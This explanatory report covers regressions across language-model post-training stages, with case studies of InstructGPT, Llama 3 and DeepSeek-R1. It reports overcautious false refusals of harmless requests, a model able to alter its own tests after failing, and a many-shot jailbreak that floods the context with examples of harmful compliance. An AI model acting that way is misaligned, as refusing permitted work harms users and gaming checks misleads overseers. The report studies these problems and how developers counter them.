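# Guarding against regressions across the stages of language model post-training

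## How post-training is staged and why one stage can undo another

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining and turns a language model from a text predictor into a usable assistant. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training continues to change these parameters in a series of stages. Each stage is one continuous run of training with its own data, objective and settings. Developers usually save a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, when a stage ends.

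Some post-training pipelines have gained stages since 2022, and each added stage can damage what the earlier ones taught. OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps. It trained the model to imitate written answers to about 13,000 prompts, fitted a model of human preferences on 33,000 prompts, and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2024, trained on about a million examples to imitate and a million preference pairs before a short round of reinforcement learning, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Some pipelines of 2026 also train specialists, which are copies of the model that each serve one domain, and combine them by on-policy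 distillation, in which a student model trains on its own outputs while a teacher scores every token.

### The training methods

Suppose a user types: "A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. How long is the journey?" A base model, meaning one fresh from pretraining, may well respond with another exam question, since one exercise tends to follow another in its training text. Lambert gives a similar example, in which a base model continues a question about the capital of France with questions about Germany and Italy. The model may already be able to do the arithmetic, but it hasn't been trained to answer questions, or to prefer a true or civil continuation to a false or abusive one. Base models reproduce the patterns of their training data indiscriminately (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026).

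In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), someone writes a good answer ("2 hours 25 minutes") to a prompt, and training raises the probability of each token in that answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This is the same next-token prediction as in pretraining, on different data. It gives the model an answer to copy but no information about how other answers compare.

In rejection sampling, the model writes its own training examples. It generates several answers to the train question, a reward model or an automatic check picks the best, and only those go back into SFT. Lambert reports that successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

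Preference training starts with a person comparing two answers, such as a bare "2:25" and a sentence that shows the working, and marking the better one. A reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model modified to output a single number, learns from many of these comparisons to score the preferred answer higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

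*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, that needs neither a reward model nor fresh answers. It takes a stored pair, the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$ to a prompt $x$. For either answer $y$, let $m(y)$ be the amount by which training has raised its log-probability:

$$m(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

DPO then minimises the loss

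$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m(y_c) - m(y_r)\,]\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference model (usually the SFT checkpoint), $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the reference. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

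Reasoning RL uses a program to score answers instead of relying on human verdicts. For the train question, the program can compare the final line with "2 hours 25 minutes" and return 1 or 0. For code, it can run tests. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a stronger training signal than subjective judgement, available for any task where correctness is objectively verifiable. Those tasks are mostly in mathematics and code.

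A widely used algorithm for reasoning RL is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The older standard, PPO, trains a second network of about the same size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO gets its estimate more cheaply: the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage $A_i$ is its reward $r_i$ minus the group mean $\bar r$, divided by the group's standard deviation $s_r$:

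$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

Suppose the model answers the train question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. If all eight answers are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

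Both RLHF and reasoning RL commonly include a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving its output distribution away from the reference model. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers, and the second is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With $\beta$ at 0.04, an answer whose probability has doubled since the start adds a penalty of about 0.03, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started and leaves it less room to gain reward. Training computes the penalty only on prompts in the current stage, so if the stage contains no translation, the penalty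 does not directly measure changes in how the model translates.

### What counts as a regression

A regression is a fall in a measured ability or behaviour, relative to an earlier checkpoint, that a later stage causes. Its size is the score $s_k$ after stage $k$ minus the best earlier score on the same test:

$$\Delta_k = s_k - \max_{j<k} s_j$$

A negative $\Delta_k$ marks a regression. Comparing with the best earlier score, and not just the previous one, catches losses that build up slowly over several stages. It also slightly overstates losses, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance. A drop of a point or less may therefore be noise.

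Computing it requires a stage table, which scores the checkpoint after each stage on the same benchmarks. *DeepSeekMath* has an early and unusually clean example. The researchers trained a small model of 1.3 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens of code and then on 150 billion tokens of mathematics. Strictly, this was continued pretraining rather than post-training, but the mechanism is the same. HumanEval and MBPP test Python programming, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

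| Checkpoint | HumanEval | MBPP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.2% | 13.0% | 24.5% |
| After code | 25.0% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| After mathematics | 12.2% | 17.0% | 36.2% |
| Change from best earlier score (points) | −12.8 | −23.0 | +11.2 |
| Code and mathematics mixed in one stage | 29.3% | 39.4% | 33.5% |

The mathematics stage erased the entire HumanEval gain from training on 400 billion tokens of code, though it would have looked like a success on MMLU alone.

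### Why a later stage does damage

All of a model's abilities share the same parameters, so an update that improves mathematics also changes parameters that programming depends on. A 2025 experiment by Chu and colleagues, which Lambert recounts, shows how severe the damage can be. They trained a model to follow directions through city streets using compass words (north, east), then tested it with "left" and "right". SFT reduced the share of steps it chose correctly from 80.8% to 1.3%, whereas reinforcement learning on the same task raised it to 91.8%.

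Shared parameters do more harm when the new data doesn't exercise the old tasks, which is usually the case. While a model trains on mathematics alone, a growing weakness in code produces no error for the training to correct. The last row of the table is good evidence that this omission was the main cause of the regression in the DeepSeek experiment, because training on the same quantities of code and mathematics mixed together left programming intact. However, without tools, the mixed model solved only 17.6% of the school problems in the GSM8K benchmark, against 21.9% for the model trained on code first and mathematics second. The researchers guessed that the model was too small to absorb both at once.

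Rewards can also favour a format or length that is harmless in training but unwelcome elsewhere. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative to the standard policy loss, cites earlier work that found a bias towards longer answers in the original GRPO objective. Judging by the formula, the bias probably arises because GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is discouraged a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 100. This favours long wrong answers over short ones. A ​habit of writing long answers is unhelpful when a user wants a one-line reply, such as the length of a train journey.

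Training on human preferences can also lead a model astray. When researchers asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model had probably learned to score hedging highly. Safety training can similarly go too far and produce false refusals, in which a model refuses harmless requests. Lambert quotes a notorious example from 2023, in which a chat model declined to explain how to kill a Linux process.

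DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so the loss can fall while both become less probable, provided the rejected one drops further. Some of the lost probability may go to answers that nobody compared or checked. Lambert adds that the practical effect is not well understood.

Regressions are not inevitable. Tülu 3's last stage used reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematical prompts alone, and by Lambert's account the model kept its abilities across a broad set of tasks. The evidence on hallucination (stating falsehoods fluently) is mixed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which reasoning models hallucinate more than other models and have more trouble recognising questions that have no answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning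 Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an ongoing dispute in which one group found that a full pipeline of SFT followed by reasoning RL reduces hallucination, while another found that RL often increases it even after SFT.

### The alignment tax

The worry that making a model helpful, honest and harmless might weaken it predates reasoning models. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) discussed this "alignment tax" in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. In a mild test at Anthropic, they left the parameters unchanged and placed a long prompt of fourteen exemplary conversations before each task. With the prompt, small models wrote worse Python, while models of 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better Python. The researchers warned that more intensive interventions might still weaken a model.

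InstructGPT was a more intensive intervention. Despite a KL penalty, the model scored below GPT-3, its base model, after RLHF on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, on HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues were concerned about such regressions because, if alignment makes a model less capable, people have an incentive to use the unaligned one.

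Their remedy was to mix pretraining back in. Alongside each RLHF update, the model also trained on ordinary pretraining text, which adds a term to the objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ controls how much weight the pretraining text gets. Adding this text reduced the regressions on every affected dataset and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, with little effect on labellers' preferences. The model still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

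Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, increasing $\beta$. This cut the reward substantially and never fully restored performance on DROP or SQuAD, and using GPT-3 itself as the reference model gave similar results. The likely reason is that the KL penalty applied only to answers to customers' prompts, whereas pretraining text is far more varied. It is less clear how much the remaining tax mattered to customers, since classification and question answering made up only about 18% of their requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

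### Four kinds of safeguard

Changing the data mixture, as InstructGPT's developers did, remains the most direct defence. In current pipelines, the added material is often general prompts and answers from outside the specialised domain, such as conversation, writing, factual questions and safety. This material takes up training time and, as the DeepSeek experiment showed, can slow progress in the specialised domain.

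Developers can also choose the order of the stages. One reason to put the most important training last is that no later stage can undo it. The drawback is that the last stage can damage what the model learned in all the earlier ones.

Some safeguards limit how much the model can change within a stage. A KL penalty does this explicitly, but a low learning rate (smaller changes at each update) or a short run has a similar effect. A limit that is too tight prevents the damage but also keeps the model from learning the new skill, as the experiment with a larger $\beta$ showed.

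The remaining option is to add a further stage aimed at restoring whatever abilities have declined. The common sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning already does some of this. In the studies that Hu and colleagues survey, reinforcement learning recovered part of the performance on unfamiliar tasks that models had lost during SFT. But once a model had overfitted during SFT and was largely memorising its examples, later training could not fully restore that performance.

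## Llama 3: six rounds of supervised and preference training

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, a family of open models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and described its training in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The paper is the fullest early account of how a leading developer post-trains a model, but it is now dated because it predates the spread of reasoning RL. Meta chose SFT, rejection sampling and DPO over more complex reinforcement learning, which it said tends to be less stable and harder to scale.

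### One round of training

Each round starts with annotators holding conversations in which two different models answer every message. The annotators mark which answer they prefer and how strongly, on a four-level scale. Meta trains only on comparisons at the top two levels, "significantly better" and "better". Annotators can also improve the preferred answer, and the edited version then ranks above both originals.

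Meta trains a reward model on these comparisons and then runs rejection sampling, typically with 10 to 30 answers per prompt. The answers usually come from the strongest model of the previous round, but Meta can instead use the checkpoint that is best at a particular skill, such as coding.

The winning answers go into SFT along with synthetic examples and a little human-curated data. SFT on the largest models lasts 8,500 to 9,000 steps. DPO follows, with $\beta$ at 0.1, mostly on the newest batches of comparisons. The answers in these batches came from recent models, so they resemble what the model in training would write. Meta also tried PPO, which needed more compute and did worse than DPO, especially on instruction-following tests.

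Meta changed the DPO loss in two ways. It stopped counting formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a message. These appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so the loss was pushing their probability up and down at once, which Meta suspected of making models repeat their endings or stop abruptly. It also added a term for the chosen answer alone, which in its simplest form gives

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - 0.2\,\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

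With the extra term, any drop in the chosen answer's probability adds to the loss, which discourages DPO from lowering both answers together.

### Where each round begins

Meta went through this cycle six times. Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, counts five preference rounds for Llama 2 and four for Nvidia's Nemotron, and suspects that the reasons for using rounds are mostly practical. Annotation companies deliver their data in batches, and a series of small training runs lets a team see early whether a project is on track.

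Meta's wording strongly suggests that each round starts again from the pretrained model instead of continuing from the model the previous round produced, though Meta doesn't say so outright. The reward model starts from the pretrained checkpoint, and SFT trains "the pre-trained language model". Only DPO starts from the output of another post-training stage, the SFT checkpoint of the same round. Meta also says that the six rounds follow the practice of its previous model, and the paper on that model, *Llama 2* (2023), describes "always starting from the base model on each new RLHF version".

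So the final parameters have been through one SFT stage and one DPO stage, rather than six of each. If round two damaged the model's French, the damaged parameters never reached round three. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of how models learn in sequence, warns that each round of updating risks eroding what earlier rounds established. Restarting removes that risk to the parameters. But the model has to relearn every post-training skill in each round, so each round's data must cover all of them. This was practical for Meta because 9,000 steps is very few compared with the pretraining schedule of 1.2 million.

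A restart doesn't prevent losses within a single round. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports low to moderate forgetting when developers train base models to follow instructions, with spikes on questions about culture and general knowledge.

A little direct evidence suggests that restarting is also better for learning. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) compared training from the base checkpoint with training from an SFT checkpoint. The model that started from the SFT checkpoint reached only 96% of the other's performance on average, perhaps because habits from the earlier training constrained it. But the evaluation covered the skill being taught, so it didn't measure forgetting.

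Training data can still carry damage from one round to the next. Llama 2's third RLHF version, for example, trained only on answers sampled from the second, and it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Since each version started from the base model, the fault probably lay in the samples. If the second version wrote few good rhymes, the third had few to learn from. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier rounds and reports that this fixed the problem, though it gives no figures.

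Llama 3 had milder versions of the same problem. In the early rounds, its model-written data contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, so Meta wrote rules to remove or rebalance them before training the next model. Meta also trained the reward model on comparisons from every round, although DPO used mainly the latest ones.

The rounds also let Meta test for regressions with little extra work. With Llama 2, it had both the old and the new model answer prompts from the next batch of annotation, which neither model had seen. Annotators were going to compare answers anyway, so their votes also showed whether the new model had become worse.

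### What the data contained

Meta rebuilt the assistant from the base model in every round, so the balance among its abilities depended mostly on the data mix. Meta adjusted this mix each round to tune performance across a wide range of benchmarks. The shares below exclude SFT safety data.

| Category | SFT examples | Preference comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 52.66% | 81.99% |
| Reasoning and tools | 21.19% | 5.89% |
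| Code | 14.89% | 6.93% |
| Exam-like questions | 8.14% | – |
| Multilingual | 3.01% | 5.19% |
| Long context | 0.11% | – |

General data is the largest category in both columns, so Llama 3 had no specialised stage that required Meta to reintroduce general data afterwards. The coding and mathematics teams didn't have their own stages either. In Interconnects, Lambert quotes a member of the post-training group who described them as separate workstreams "funneling data into the same, simple loop".

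### Averaging checkpoints

At every stage (reward model, SFT and DPO), Meta trained several versions with different data or settings and then averaged their parameters. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), which Meta cites, showed that averaging often works for models that share a starting point.

Suppose two SFT runs start from the same base parameters $\theta_0$. Run A has extra code in its data and changes the parameters by $\delta_A$, while run B has extra conversation and changes them by $\delta_B$. The average is

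$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_A + \theta_B) = \theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_A + \delta_B)$$

A change that both runs made survives in full. A change that only one run made is halved, and opposite changes cancel.

Averaging two checkpoints usually keeps more than half of each one's advantage, because error tends to rise slowly near a good solution and faster further away. Suppose a model has a single parameter $x$, with an error of $x^2$ on code and $(1-x)^2$ on conversation. Checkpoint A, at $x=0$, has an error of 0 on code and 1 on conversation. Checkpoint B, at $x=1$, has the reverse. Their average, at $x=0.5$, has an error of 0.25 on each, so it keeps three quarters of each checkpoint's advantage.

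This depends on both checkpoints lying in the same bowl of the error surface. If a ridge separates them, the average may be worse than either. Wortsman and colleagues build on earlier evidence that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained parameters usually share a bowl, but a high learning rate can push one outside it. Plain averaging is therefore risky. When Wortsman and colleagues averaged 72 versions of an image classifier, the result scored 79.97% on the ImageNet benchmark, slightly below the best single version at 80.38%. They got 81.03% by adding versions to the average one at a time, best first, and keeping only those that didn't lower accuracy on held-out images.

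Averaging can turn out much worse when the language models differ widely. Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Souper-Model*, averaged four 70-billion-parameter models from different developers and tested them on calling software tools. The equally weighted average scored 68.33%, while the best of the four models scored 78.56%. Choosing the models carefully and weighting them unequally raised the average's score to 80.68%. Meta's versions came from one pipeline and were probably much more similar to each other.

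Averaging can also undo a regression if one of the checkpoints predates it. Hugging Face found that *SmolLM3* (2025), its model with 3 billion parameters, had become worse at long texts. It traced the loss to an earlier stage of reasoning training, and noted that the preference data contained nothing longer than 24,000 tokens. It then blended 90% of the finished model with 10% of an earlier checkpoint that still handled long texts well, and the blend recovered the base model's score on RULER, a long-context benchmark.

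It is unsettled how far to rely on model averaging. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that, in experiments on a different model with 3 billion parameters, blending the parameters from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off between alignment and forgetting of the methods compared. But *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* concludes that merging models does not yet reliably reduce forgetting across post-training pipelines. Meta gives no scores for Llama 3 with and without averaging, and Lambert, writing in Interconnects, counts averaging among the marginal gains outside the core loop.

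### Three losses and their repairs

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta describes several setbacks but gives no scores for them. The clearest regression between stages concerned long texts. Late in pretraining, Meta had used about 800 billion tokens to extend the model's text limit from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. It raised the limit in six steps, moving on only once the model's scores on short texts had fully recovered and it could find a hidden fact anywhere in a text of the new length. SFT on only short examples then caused significant regressions in the model's ability to handle long texts.

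People find it tedious to read and annotate very long documents, so Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 write the long-document training examples. Some examples asked questions about one passage but gave the model the whole document. Others asked for a summary of a long document. For code, Meta removed a file from a repository and asked the model to identify which other files depended on it and to rewrite the missing file. Making these examples 0.1% of the training mix gave the best balance between performance on short and long texts.

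That figure understates how much long-context data Meta used. A long-context example in its SFT data averages about 38,000 tokens, compared with 846 for the data as a whole, so 0.11% of the examples contain about 5% of the tokens the model reads. Most of those tokens are context, though, and Meta trains the model only to produce answers. Long-context examples supply about 0.3% of the tokens in the final answers.

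The 0.1% figure is not a general recipe. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024), which introduced the long-context model ProLong, reports that SFT on short conversations alone worked best and that even 1% of synthetic long data did harm. The paper suggests that Meta's far larger set of short examples may explain the difference, since a model trained longer on short texts can lose more of its ability to handle long ones. Consistent with this, Meta found that DPO on short texts alone did not damage long-context ability, provided the SFT model was good at it. Meta suspects this is because DPO ran for fewer steps.

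An attempt to clean the data caused another setback. Some of the coding answers that rejection sampling had selected contained bugs, so Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 give each answer a point for correctness and a point for style, and kept only those with both. Benchmark scores fell because the filter removed a disproportionate number of difficult prompts, which are the most likely to get flawed answers. Meta kept the standard but revised the answers to the hardest prompts until they passed, which returned difficult examples to the data without the bugs.

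The third problem affected only the largest model. The 8B and 70B models improved markedly when they trained on data from a larger model, but the 405B model had no larger model to learn from. Training it on its own output didn't help and could make it worse. That is to be expected if nobody checks the output, because SFT then reinforces the model's mistakes along with its successes.

Meta addressed this by running the code. Llama 3 wrote programming problems inspired by random snippets of real code, then solutions, then tests for those solutions. Software checked each solution for errors and ran the tests. When something failed, Meta gave the model the error messages and had it try again, and only conversations that passed every check went into SFT. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. The process produced roughly a million conversations, out of a total of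 2.7 million synthetic coding examples. The check is imperfect because the model wrote the tests and could change them after a failure, and Meta acknowledges that passing does not guarantee correctness.

To check facts, Meta had Llama 3 generate questions about passages from its pretraining data, answer each one several times, and grade the answers against the passage. When its answers were consistently informative but wrong, Meta trained the model to decline the question. The principle was that post-training should teach a model to recognise what it knows rather than add knowledge.

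### Specialists that supplied data

Meta needed better coding data for Llama 3 than a general model could supply, but training Llama 3 heavily on code would have put its other abilities at risk. Meta therefore copied the model partway through pretraining and trained the copy on a trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code. It then post-trained the copy with a focus on code and used it to write answers for rejection sampling and to help generate synthetic examples. Annotators also worked with this copy when they judged code.

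Meta trained the multilingual specialist the same way, by continuing pretraining on a mix that was 90% multilingual tokens. Annotators used it to produce better data in languages other than English until the main pretraining run finished.

The main model never went through either of these lopsided stages. Its pretraining mix was about 17% code and 8% multilingual text. It learned from the specialists only through examples, which Meta could filter and mix with other training data. This guarded against the kind of loss that the mathematics stage caused in the *DeepSeekMath* experiment. If Llama 3's code specialist got worse at French or poetry, that did not affect the main model as long as Meta used the specialist only for code. Some developers have since used specialists as teachers that score a student model's tokens, which transfers more information than finished examples do.

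The specialists' contribution is harder to determine. Human annotations made up only 2.4% of the multilingual SFT data, for instance, while 44.2% came from existing language datasets and 34.6% was translated reasoning data.

### Violations and false refusals

A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer but is useless, so Meta tracked two rates. The violation rate is the share of answers that break Meta's safety policy, measured on adversarial prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, measured on borderline prompts that look suspicious. One of Meta's examples is a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend. The tests contained more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability.

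An earlier experiment shows why false refusals need their own test. For *Llama 2*, Meta trained six versions with the same helpfulness data, about 900,000 examples, and increasing amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples. Safety scores rose steeply and the average helpfulness score stayed level, but false refusals also rose. Even with all the safety data, they affected only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, too few to show up in an average. They were far more common on a set of 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

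Meta trained Llama 3 on borderline prompts as well as testing it on them. Adversarial prompts alone teach a model to refuse prompts that contain alarming words. Borderline prompts with similar wording and helpful answers teach it to pay attention to what the user is asking. Meta used a higher ratio of borderline examples in the more difficult risk areas. It also included both adversarial and borderline examples in DPO, and found that pairs worked especially well when the chosen and rejected answers were very different in meaning.

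The best proportions of safety and helpfulness data depended on the size of the model. Meta trained 8B and 70B models on a range of mixes and compared their rates of safety violations and false refusals. The 8B model needed a larger share of safety data to become as safe as the 70B model, and its false refusals were harder to keep down. Larger models were better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones, so Meta gave each size its own mix. A mix tuned on a small model to save compute might therefore make a large one refuse too much.

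The finished 405B model still showed the trade-off. It had a significantly lower violation rate than a rival open model but refused more harmless prompts. Adding Llama Guard, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs, generally lowered violations further and raised refusals. Outsiders can't reproduce these comparisons, because the tests are internal and Meta didn't name the competitors. The published rates also cover only finished models, so they don't show whether DPO improved or weakened the safety achieved by SFT.

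Long inputs leave room for an attack that fills the conversation with examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests. Meta added SFT examples in which the model behaves safely despite such a history. This largely neutralised the attack, even when it used 256 examples, with little or no increase in false refusals. But safety in English didn't readily carry over to other languages, so each needed its own data. The largest model was also not the safest on every test. On prompts designed to make the models run malicious code, the 405B model complied 10.4% of the time and the 70B model 3.8%.

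## DeepSeek-R1: returning to general data after reasoning training

DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. It went through two RL stages with a large SFT stage between them, whereas Llama 3's post-training included no reasoning RL. People had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times by the time Nature published a peer-reviewed account of it, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

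DeepSeek first described R1's training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The expanded version, from January 2026, includes a table of scores by training stage, with three intermediate checkpoints called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. Newer models have overtaken R1, but few developers have published anything comparable. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) describes the R1 and Qwen3 pipelines as the most completely documented public examples of training that combines SFT and RL.

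### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reasoning RL without any SFT to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. Training rewarded the model equally for passing automatic checks of correctness and for putting its reasoning between two markers. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions.

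R1 does not inherit R1-Zero's parameters. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and used R1-Zero only to draft training examples.

| Checkpoint | Starting point | Training |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | Reasoning RL |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | SFT on thousands of "cold-start" examples |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | Reasoning RL with an added language reward |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | SFT on about 800,000 mixed examples |
| R1 | Dev3 | RL on reasoning, joined near the end by helpfulness and safety |

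The cold-start examples give RL a better model to start from. DeepSeek made them by sampling several answers per prompt from R1-Zero and keeping those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational first-person style, a language model rewrote more the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek chose this style mainly for product reasons, since users find such reasoning easier to follow, but it acknowledges that the style may also lead users to trust the model more than they should.

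A cold start also helps because RL can only reinforce behaviour that the model already produces sometimes. DeepSeek relied on this again in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), where it used carefully worded prompts to get a model to call tools in the middle of its reasoning. The model did this only occasionally, but often enough for RL to reinforce it.

### Where the large SFT stage starts

According to DeepSeek's own papers, Dev3 came from fine-tuning V3-Base, not Dev2, the checkpoint that reasoning RL had just produced. The original *DeepSeek-R1* says that DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the 800,000 examples for two epochs, or passes through the data. The expanded *DeepSeek-R1* gives V3-Base as the starting point for both SFT stages, with two to three epochs. Wang and colleagues instead describe the large SFT stage as continuing from Dev2, as the consecutive names suggest.

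So what Dev2 had learned from RL could reach Dev3 only as text. Dev2 wrote solutions, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones and trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate them. Very little reasoning ability was lost in the transfer. Dev3 scored 78.1% on AIME before any RL of its own, compared with 74.0% for Dev2.

DeepSeek's work on smaller models supports this. Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, scored 72.6% on AIME after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on the same 800,000 examples. It scored only 47.0% when DeepSeek instead applied more than 10,000 steps of reasoning RL directly to the base model.

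If Dev3 scores lower than Dev2 on some test, the SFT stage can't have overwritten Dev2's parameters, because Dev3 was trained from the base model, not from Dev2. Either the SFT examples didn't transfer the ability, or the base model learned something from them that lowers its score on that test.

The same caution applies to gains. Dev3 follows instructions better than Dev2, which is evidence that a base model can learn reasoning and general skills together from one mixture, much as the small *DeepSeekMath* model kept its programming ability when it trained on code and mathematics in the same stage. This isn't evidence that general data can repair a model that reasoning RL has damaged. A team that continued from its own RL checkpoint would be running a different experiment, and R1's scores wouldn't predict the outcome.

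### The 800,000 examples

DeepSeek built the mixture from two sources. About 600,000 examples are reasoning problems that Dev2 solved. This set is broader than the RL data because it includes questions whose answers no simple rule can check. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary assistant built on the same base model, checked some of those answers by comparing them with reference answers. DeepSeek also removed chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because Dev3 would otherwise have learned to write the same way.

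The other 200,000 or so examples cover writing, role-play, factual questions, translation, questions about the model itself, and some software engineering. Many come from the SFT data for DeepSeek-V3. This let DeepSeek take general skills from V3, which had already learned them, instead of from Dev2, whose RL had focused on problems with checkable answers. V3 also wrote a chain of thought for some of these tasks, but simple messages such as "hello" got a direct reply.

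The expanded *DeepSeek-R1* gives the number of examples in each domain and their average length, from which the share of tokens follows.

| Domain | Examples | Share of examples | Average tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49.1% | 6,094 | 55.9% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26.2% | 7,436 | 36.4% |
| Science | 10,124 | 1.3% | 4,929 | 1.2% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1.3% | 2,739 | 0.7% |
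| General | 177,812 | 22.1% | 1,420 | 5.9% |

General data makes up more than a fifth of the examples but only about 6% of the tokens, because a worked mathematics solution is over four times as long as a typical general example. If every token counts equally in the loss, general data gets much less weight than its share of the examples. For comparison, general English made up more than half of the SFT examples for Llama 3.

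The mixture also contains almost no follow-up questions, because its conversations average between 1.0 and 1.1 rounds. DeepSeek acknowledges that this may limit R1 in longer conversations. In January 2025, it listed multi-turn conversation among the tasks where R1 fell short of V3, along with function calling, complex role-play and producing output in JSON, a structured data format.

### Which losses the later stages repaired

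The stage table covers 21 measures, and the twelve below show the main changes. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use another language model to judge answers to open-ended prompts. The other scores are mostly percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
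| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (practical coding) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended prompts) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended prompts) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
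| DROP (questions about a passage) | 89.1 | 89.8 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| C-Eval (Chinese multiple choice) | 92.8 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |
| C-SimpleQA (obscure facts, in Chinese) | 66.4 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |

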